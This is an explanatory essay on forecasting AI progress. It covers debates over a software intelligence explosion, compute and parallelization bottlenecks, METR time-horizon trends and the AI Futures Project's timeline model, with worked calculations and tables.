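Tadepalli argues that an explosion requires two kinds of improvement to be fast enough. AI must take over more research tasks, or the tasks that still need people will hold up the rest. It must also do each task with less compute, because the same chips have to cover more and more tasks. He estimates returns of 3.45 for the first (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for the second, the value in the table above. Both exceed 1 in 49% of his simulations, but he warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion,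 while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did.

An acceleration could also be short. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI will probably help more with some parts of training than with others, and that some parts have little room to improve. Suppose two processes each use half of the compute in a training run, and AI makes one of them 10 times as efficient. The run becomes about 1.8 times as efficient, and further improvements to that process alone can't make the run more than twice as efficient as it was originally.

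There is also a slower loop, in which better models bring in more revenue, which pays for the chips and data that make the next models better. Together with the loop through software, it could produce an acceleration that neither could sustain alone. But the revenue loop depends on building data centers as well as on improving algorithms, and local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data center projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

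### Experiments as a bottleneck

More efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, but it doesn't provide more chips for their experiments. Critics of the intelligence explosion hypothesis argue that because machine learning depends on experiments, even a huge number of AI researchers would soon be waiting for results. They also argue that improvements would keep getting harder to find, so progress would slow down.

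Economists describe how well one input can replace another with the formula

pace = [α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here K is compute for experiments, L is research labor, α is the weight on compute, and ρ measures how easily labor can replace compute. If ρ is 0, the formula becomes K^α × L^(1−α), the form of Greenblatt's formula, and enough labor can always speed up research. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labor grows, so the pace of research can't exceed α^(1/ρ) × K.

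With K equal to 1 and equal weights on the two inputs, the formula gives these speeds, as multiples of the starting pace:

| ρ | With 1,000 times the labor | With unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 32 | No limit |

Estimates from other parts of the economy range from about −1.2 to −0.15. Epoch AI has used the value for American manufacturing, −0.4, to argue that an explosion would end early.

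Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), also by Davidson, gives several reasons to expect a value closer to zero in AI research. Studies of other industries usually cover roughly twofold changes in the ratio of labor to capital, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. Over longer periods, companies reorganize to make better use of whichever input is plentiful, and fast AI researchers might do this within days or weeks.

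AIs that do research could become smarter as well as more numerous. In a survey of eight human AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be 6 times as fast if all of a company's researchers were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Smarter researchers can design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early and learn more from small ones.

Davidson also argues that when training becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. A critic could object that only experiments close to the size of the largest training runs matter, and better software doesn't allow more of those. Davidson responds that the largest runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips over the previous ten years, so the world could run fewer such experiments, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow down.

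This is good evidence that a shortage of near-frontier experiments hasn't stopped progress so far. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if compute stopped growing, because training runs grew throughout that period and some of the measured progress came from using existing methods at larger scales.

Davidson thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, which would let an explosion begin but might stop it after a few orders of magnitude. The difference between those values matters even at the start, since 1,000 times the labor gives a tenfold speedup at −0.2 and a 32-fold speedup at 0. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure ρ directly from changes in the relative prices of labor and compute at AI companies, but their results were inconclusive.

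The two sides are closer on the odds than their arguments suggest. In 2025, Davidson gave a 10 to 40% chance that effective training compute could increase 100,000-fold in less than a year without more hardware. In Epoch AI's newsletter, Ho, who expects strong compute bottlenecks, gives about a 15% chance of that much software progress in a year. A 100,000-fold increase is much larger than three years of progress, which would be about 1,700-fold at the 12-fold yearly growth from the opening example.

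### Dividing research among many workers

Even with enough chips, a million AI researchers might not be much more useful than a thousand, because many of them could develop the same algorithms. The standard model allows for some duplication when λ is below 1, but it still implies that adding enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because someone has to find an improvement, install it and test it before the next round can begin. He proposes that current tools limit how many researchers can work productively at once. If tools can coordinate 10,000 AI researchers and a company has a million, another million adds nothing until the tools improve.

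Experiments account for part of this limit, because each includes calculations that must wait for earlier ones. If testing an idea takes four experiments in a row, each a week long, extra agents can test other ideas at the same time, but they can't finish this one in less than four weeks. Faster chips could shorten the sequence, but more of the same chips might not.

Coordination sets the other part. AI researchers have some advantages here, since new copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and results without months of training. But copies of one model also have similar blind spots, so they may pursue the same wrong ideas. Trammell expects the switch from human to AI researchers to raise the limit a great deal once, and then further progress would depend on how fast the tools for coordination improve:

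- If they improve at least as fast as research effort grows, the standard model still holds.
- If they improve faster than the technology itself but more slowly than research effort, an explosion still happens, but more slowly.
- If they improve only fast enough to support steady exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it rise indefinitely.

An r above 1 is therefore no longer enough to predict an explosion, although in Trammell's model an r below 1 still rules one out.

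There is little evidence on where the limit lies. In METR's test on the nanoGPT speedrun, an agent found improvements cheaply at first, but its results roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars, while returns to spending on human labor declined much more slowly. The agent's curve comes from a single run, and the test measured the value of more spending rather than more researchers. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of agents the same speedrun task for a fixed time and observing when additional agents mostly duplicate each other's work. Repeating this test as coordination tools improve would show how quickly the limit rises.

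### Improvements that depend on growing compute

The estimates of r have a further problem if past gains in software depended on larger training runs. Analysts usually assume that capability is C = A × T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with an extreme alternative:

C = min(A, T) × T

In this version, better algorithms help only as long as there is enough compute to use them. Suppose A and T are both 10, so C is 100. If both double, C rises to 400, and an analyst who assumes the usual formula divides C by T and correctly finds that efficiency has doubled from 10 to 20. But if only A doubles, C stays at 100. Better algorithms alone can't raise capability above T², however many AI researchers work on them.

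The truth presumably lies between the two formulas. Forethought used the first version of the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues to estimate the size of the effect. As training runs grew, efficiency rose 21,400-fold, doubling about every 7 months. With training compute fixed at 10^18 FLOPs, it would have risen only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months.

Since r is proportional to the growth rate of efficiency, this correction would roughly halve r, lowering Ho and Whitfill's value for language models from 1.89 to about 1. But the current version of the reconstruction has a much smaller total, and 10^18 FLOPs is tiny compared with modern training runs, so the correction could be quite different at the frontier.

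Progress may also be faster than this correction implies. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found methods that work best at large scales because they expected compute to keep growing. If compute were fixed, they would have more reason to look for methods that use it better, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Forethought adds that today's much larger training runs may have made possible improvements that past researchers couldn't have found or tested.

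Ho points out that scale dependence might matter less for improvements in data. AI researchers could perhaps make large gains by building better reinforcement learning environments, without larger training runs. He still thinks an explosion is less likely than he did before he considered scale dependence.

### Davidson's correction

Davidson accepts that scale-dependent improvements make an explosion less likely, but argues that the effect is probably small because of how AI companies measure progress. He guesses that they compare each new set of methods with recent ones, not with methods from a decade ago. Training compute grows much less between two recent models than over a decade, so its growth inflates the result less.

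His illustrative company trains a model with 10^25 FLOPs in 2025 and one with 3 × 10^25 FLOPs in 2026, using better algorithms. The company could measure the gain in two ways:

| Calculation | Compute used by the 2026 algorithms | Compute the 2025 algorithms would need for the same result | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 3 × 10^25 | 10^26 | About 3 times |
| Compute held constant | 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 2.5 times |

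For the second calculation, the company has to train a smaller version of the 2026 model with the same compute as the 2025 model. This calculation is the better guide to an explosion, because training compute would hardly grow during one.

Even in Davidson's example, the correction could determine whether an explosion is possible. The usual gain is 3.3 before rounding, and ln 2.5/ln 3.3 is about 0.76, so r falls by roughly a quarter. An r of 1.2 would fall to 0.91, below the threshold of 1 needed for an explosion, while an r of 1.5 would fall only to 1.14. Several published estimates of r are close enough to 1 for the correction to matter, although those based on image recognition or prices would need different corrections.

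The second calculation also leaves out some of the benefit of growing compute. It shows how well the 2026 algorithms work in a smaller training run, but researchers might have discovered fewer of those algorithms if their compute budget had stayed fixed.

### What laboratories could publish

Davidson wants AI companies to publish the results of this downscaled test. If the gain at constant compute is generally close to the usual figure, as in his example, scale dependence is only a modest obstacle. If the gain were 1.2 instead of 2.5, r would fall by about 85%, and none of the central estimates would stay above 1. Tests at several scales and over several years would be more informative, since one year may include an unusual discovery.

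Cunningham and colleagues also ask companies for the training compute of models released after 2024, and for their research spending on staff, experiments, data and AI agents over time. These figures would improve estimates of both growth rates in r. Direct records of how many technical advances AI produced would help measure how much each gain in capability contributes to research.

A company could test whether labor can replace compute by randomly giving teams different amounts of each and comparing their progress. Because this would be expensive, Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labor instead of human labor, or asking managers how much faster their teams would work with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

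The survey would be cheap, but doubling the labor is too small a change to reveal ρ. In the formula with equal weights, twice the labor makes research 1.41 times as fast if ρ is 0 and 1.38 times as fast if ρ is −0.4, a difference few managers could detect. With ten times the labor, research would be 3.2 times as fast if ρ is 0 and 2.4 times as fast if ρ is −0.4, so experiments with much larger teams of AI agents would be a better test.

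## How future contributions are forecast

Until AI companies publish more of these figures, forecasters have to rely mostly on public data. The simplest method is to extend a trend in capability, such as the ECI or the time horizon. The forecaster doesn't need to know what caused the trend, but has to assume the same mix of causes will continue. Other forecasters project compute, software and the remaining drivers separately, then combine them. This can show what happens if one driver slows down, provided the forecaster knows how the drivers depend on each other. Simulations add the feedback from better models to faster research, but they need a number for every link in that loop, including links that nobody has measured well.

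### Testing for a change in the trend

Forecasters have to decide what shape a trend has before extending it. In March 2025, METR found that exponential growth fitted its time horizons much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. Epoch AI ran a broader test in April 2026 on four metrics: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on the coding benchmark WeirdML V2.

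Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways, in case the choice of models affected the result. One version kept only models that set a new record, and another kept the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A third used the best score available on each day. The fourth was similar but drew straight lines between records, so that more frequent releases wouldn't look like faster progress.

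The researchers then fitted eight curves to each version. These were a single straight line, separate lines for models with and without reasoning, a line that could bend once, and five curves that steepen over time. The most extreme was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date.

A flexible curve can fit past data well and still predict badly, so Epoch AI tested the curves on data it had not used to fit them. It fitted each curve to the models released up to a certain date, measured the prediction error over the next six months, then added one more data point and repeated the test. It also left out individual points to see whether a different curve would perform best.

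Three of the four metrics had accelerated. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted those three best overall, but several of the steepening curves did nearly as well. The tests therefore show that progress became faster, but not whether it has settled at a new steady rate or is still accelerating, which matters more for a forecast several years ahead.

WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, unlike the settings in which companies have trained their models most heavily. Its data also cover only about a year before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change.

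A separate analysis by Epoch AI found that the best ECI score began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. Epoch AI suspects that reasoning models and the growing use of reinforcement learning caused the acceleration, but the first reasoning model in its data, o1-preview, came out five months after the ECI break. Either the estimated date is a little early or something else also contributed. The slope before the break is uncertain because GPT-4's score of 125.8 has an interval from 114.6 to 132.7.

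### Checking old forecasts

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues found that METR's time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

The horizon had been about one hour in March 2025, when METR's long-run trend was a doubling every seven months. To predict the horizon after 20 months, divide 20 by the doubling time and raise 2 to that power:

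| Doubling time | Doublings in 20 months | Horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 2.9 | 7 hours |
| 3.6 months | 5.6 | 47 hours |
| 4.2 months, implied by METR's result | 4.8 | 27 hours |

The seven-month trend was too low by a factor of almost 4. The 3.6-month trend was too high by a factor of 1.7, which is less than three months of growth at that rate. METR calculated the 3.6-month trend later, from data that include the newer models, so it isn't a forecast from 2025. A fitted line needn't pass through the first and last models. The factor of 1.7 would appear if, for example, the best model of March 2025 was slightly ahead of the trend, or the best one in November 2026 was already a few months old.

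The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks between the two measurements. According to METR (2026), its original set had 14 tasks of eight hours or longer, and the January 2026 version had 31. METR had measured human times for only 5 of those 31. The November set added much longer tasks. If the new tasks are easier for AI than old tasks that take people the same amount of time, the horizon rises even if the models don't improve. If they are harder, the new horizon understates the improvement.

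ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in human times could shift horizons on the older tasks by a factor of 2.3. If the new horizon alone had an error of that size, it could be between 12 and 62 hours, which implies a doubling time of 5.6 to 3.4 months. Even 5.6 months is faster than the old seven-month trend. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found ends at about 30 minutes, so it shouldn't affect this comparison, but differences in token budgets could.

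Forecasts recorded in advance are a fairer test. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, August 2025) reviews earlier arguments that much more reinforcement learning might bring eight-hour horizons by then. GPT-5 reached a little over two hours. The doubling time had fallen to about 135 days, from 185 in 2024 and 210 over the longer run, so progress had sped up but was still much slower than those arguments suggested.

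Ajeya Cotra made the opposite mistake, at least at first. In January 2026, her median forecast for the time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 60% chance of it falling between 15 and 40. The long-run trend implied a little under 20. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours within weeks, and concluded that her forecast was much too conservative. METR's later figure of 27 hours is close to her original median. The new tasks may have given lower horizons than the old ones would have, but the later figure is also a reason not to revise a forecast too far after one result, especially one with an interval from 5 to 66 hours.

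### How long each driver can keep growing

A trend can continue after one of its causes weakens if other causes make up for it. A forecaster has to consider the limits on each driver to judge how likely this is.

Spending on compute has the clearest limit. Three more years of fourfold annual growth would raise Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure from about $40 billion a year to about $2.6 trillion. Revenue could pay for part of the increase, but its growth is limited too. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the revenue of the leading AI companies at roughly $20 billion, growing about fourfold a year. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, most of the world's economic output, around the end of 2031.

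Growth in compute spending therefore has to slow within a few years unless AI transforms the economy first. Epoch AI estimates that chip performance per dollar improves by 49% a year, so compute would still grow about 1.5-fold a year if spending became constant.

Gains from data may slow once developers have used up the stock of human-written text, around 2028 by the median estimate. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, guesses that modeling data separately would make the group's predicted dates slightly later.

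Daniel Kokotajlo, Lifland's colleague, argued in December 2025 that much of the acceleration since 2024 came from the one-time rise in reinforcement learning's share of training compute. He thought a slowdown within the next year or two was more likely than not. METR's 3.6-month doubling time suggests that the slowdown hadn't begun by November 2026, but his forecast covers another year.

If successful attempts cost about 3% as much as a person, as in METR's data, inference spending can grow about 33-fold before an AI costs as much as a person. If spending per hour of human work tripled each year, it would reach that limit in a little over three years. The gain may be modest. If the time horizon grew with spending as it did with tokens in AISI's cybersecurity tests, 33 times the spending would lengthen it about tenfold, which equals one year of progress at the current rate in METR's data.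 If tokens became cheaper, usage could grow further before an AI cost as much as a person.

### If growth in compute halves

In the earlier example, effective compute grows 12-fold a year, with a factor of 4 from compute and 3 from software. If each 2.72-fold gain in effective compute adds roughly 6.5 ECI points, and the time horizon doubles with roughly every 5 points, then the time horizon doubles every 3.7 months, almost exactly what METR measured.

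Suppose compute growth slows from two doublings a year to one. If software progress doesn't depend on compute, it continues at a factor of 3 a year. But some software improvements depend on scale. If half of software progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, slows in proportion to compute growth, the yearly factor falls from 3 to 3^0.75, or about 2.3.

The table starts from a 27-hour horizon and assumes that the horizon's growth slows in proportion to the growth of effective compute on a logarithmic scale:

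| Scenario | Compute, yearly factor | Software, yearly factor | Effective compute, yearly factor | Horizon doubling time | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 4 | 3 | 12 | 3.6 months | 2,700 hours |
| Software independent of compute | 2 | 3 | 6 | 5.0 months | 760 hours |
| Software half dependent on compute | 2 | 2.3 | 4.6 | 5.9 months | 450 hours |

A person works about 2,000 hours a year, so the slowdown reduces the predicted horizon from more than a year of work to three to five months. If all software progress depended on compute growth, the doubling time would be 7.2 months, about the same as METR's original trend. The one-half share in the last row is invented, and the real share could be very different, but the slowdown is considerable even if software progress doesn't depend on compute growth.

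Earlier forecasts of this kind often underestimated how fast the drivers would grow. A 2020 report by Cotra compared training compute with the human brain and gave a median date of 2050 for transformative AI, AI with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution. Davidson's later Full Takeoff Model also included AI's help with research and originally predicted human-level AI around 2040. AI Futures Project reports that compute and algorithms improved faster than Davidson had expected, and that updating those inputs moves the model's prediction to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

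### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project is best known for AI 2027, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The group's newer simulation, the AI Futures Model, projects how much compute and how many staff the leading company will have. It then repeats these steps:

1. Multiply training compute by software efficiency to get effective compute.
2. Use effective compute to estimate how much coding AI can do and how good its "research taste" is, meaning its skill at choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results.
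3. Combine coding, research taste and compute for experiments into total research effort.
4. Use research effort to raise software efficiency, with each improvement harder to find than the last, and return to step 1.

The simulation mainly produces dates for several milestones. One is the automated coder, an AI that a company would give up all its human programmers to keep. Another is the superhuman AI researcher, which also matches the best human's research taste, so a company no longer needs human researchers. Later milestones lead up to superintelligence. The forecasters run the simulation many times with different values for the uncertain inputs, which gives a range of dates.

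Once AI does all the coding, a shortage of experiments limits the benefit of coding faster. Whether progress keeps accelerating then depends mostly on whether research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. With Lifland's median inputs in December 2025, each doubling of research speed took 20% longer than the last, so taste alone wasn't enough to sustain acceleration. The doublings became faster in 38% of his simulations. The threshold between slower and faster doublings is similar to r = 1, but here the loop is driven by taste rather than the number of AI researchers.

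### Inputs that move the dates

The assumed shape of the time-horizon trend affects the forecast most. Kokotajlo expects the trend to steepen even without help from AI research, since an AI that outperformed people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. Assuming steady exponential growth instead delayed his forecast date for an automated coder by five years, to 2034. If the horizon also doubled every four months, the date was 2030.

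Forecasts also depend heavily on how they model AI's help with research. With Lifland's median inputs, the AI 2027 model predicted a superhuman coder, a similar milestone, in January 2027, while the December 2025 version predicted one in December 2031. About two years of the five-year difference came from smaller speedups before full automation, partly because the old model left out diminishing returns and contained a bug. Slower growth in compute and staff, the need for experiments, and other changes to the inputs each added about a year.

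Because nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added methods based on company revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers. The simplest version of the latter assumes that the speedup minus 1 grows exponentially:

months until automated coder = T × log₂((U_AC − 1)/(U_now − 1))

Here U_now is the current speedup, U_AC is the speedup an automated coder would provide, and T is the doubling time. Kokotajlo's values in August 2026 were 2, 20 and 5 months, which give 21 months. Changing one input at a time gives:

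| Change | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| An automated coder requires a 32-fold speedup | September 2028 |
| Current speedup of 1.2 | May 2029 |

The current speedup is therefore worth measuring carefully, even though it seems less dramatic than the one at the end. METR's trial found a speedup of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, probably an underestimate, while Anthropic's staff reported about 4 times. The three methods gave similar dates for an automated coder, which encouraged the forecasters, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the methods share the rest of the simulation and the same people chose uncertain inputs for all of them.

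The group has changed its dates considerably as new results arrived:

| Forecast | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) attribute the April change mainly to faster growth in the time horizon. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80%-reliability horizon he thought an automated coder needed from three years to one. With a doubling time of four months, this reduction alone moves the date about six months earlier.

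### The November 2026 update

A much larger revision came from METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled, with AI responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone made progress 1.7 times as fast, consistent with 2^0.8. Even the most aggressive forecast from August had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November.

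The forecasters then kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7-fold speedup. In half of these, a superhuman AI researcher arrived by February 2027. Also requiring that AI had sped up progress 1.2-fold in May gave later dates. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. All the forecasters now think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive during 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development.

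The February date deserves little weight because it comes from selecting the simulation runs that match a result in the most extreme 4%. This assumes that the simulation is right and that events took an unusual path, but the simulation may be wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for errors and reached no firm conclusion about what had gone wrong.

The factor of 1.7 is also a weak basis for a forecast, because it depends on METR's uncertain figure of 80%. If Tadepalli is right that AI's direct help explains only 44% of the acceleration, the factor falls to 2^0.44, or about 1.4. If overall progress was only 1.3 times as fast, which METR said would not surprise it, the factor is about 1.2 even with an 80% share. A forecast of a superhuman researcher within months should not depend so heavily on one uncertain estimate, though the simpler extrapolations also give fairly early dates.

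The group's earlier scenario, AI 2027, has so far predicted somewhat faster progress than has occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure later revised to about 75%. By August, they put it at 70 to 90%. In November, however, they calculated that AI's effect on the pace of research was five months ahead of the scenario.

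### The critics' case

The most detailed criticism concerns the benchmark trends behind such forecasts. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these trends with data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google. Naam estimates from ECI scores that the best models should have a time horizon of 26.7 hours, which is similar to METR's figure but calculated separately. This is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, which implies that models can reliably do only about 12 minutes of real research work at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

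Those ratios compare the companies' models with the best model anywhere. When Naam compares the same models, the benchmark estimates at 80% reliability are 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times too high for Google. Employees may also give agents some tasks that nobody could complete, and Anthropic's models might do better, but these possibilities would have to account for a very large gap.

A constant gap would only delay a forecast. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap means a delay of about 18 months. Naam also makes the stronger claim that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the forecasts predict. If that continues, the gap will widen and the delay will become much longer. But his comparison covers only June to October 2026, a short period for measuring a trend.

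The AI Futures Model also assumes that research taste improves along with effective compute, but METR's newer tests give reason for caution. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Designing a useful evaluation is more like choosing a good experiment than fixing a program is. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are only two tasks, however, and models could improve at them quickly.

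Kokotajlo has similar doubts about relying on the time horizon. He doesn't know whether an automated coder needs a horizon of one month or a hundred years, and he worried in 2025 that METR might have to stop measuring by 2027 because building and timing long tasks costs so much. He would rather extrapolate good measurements of how much AI speeds up programmers, taken every six months over several years, but nobody has such a series.
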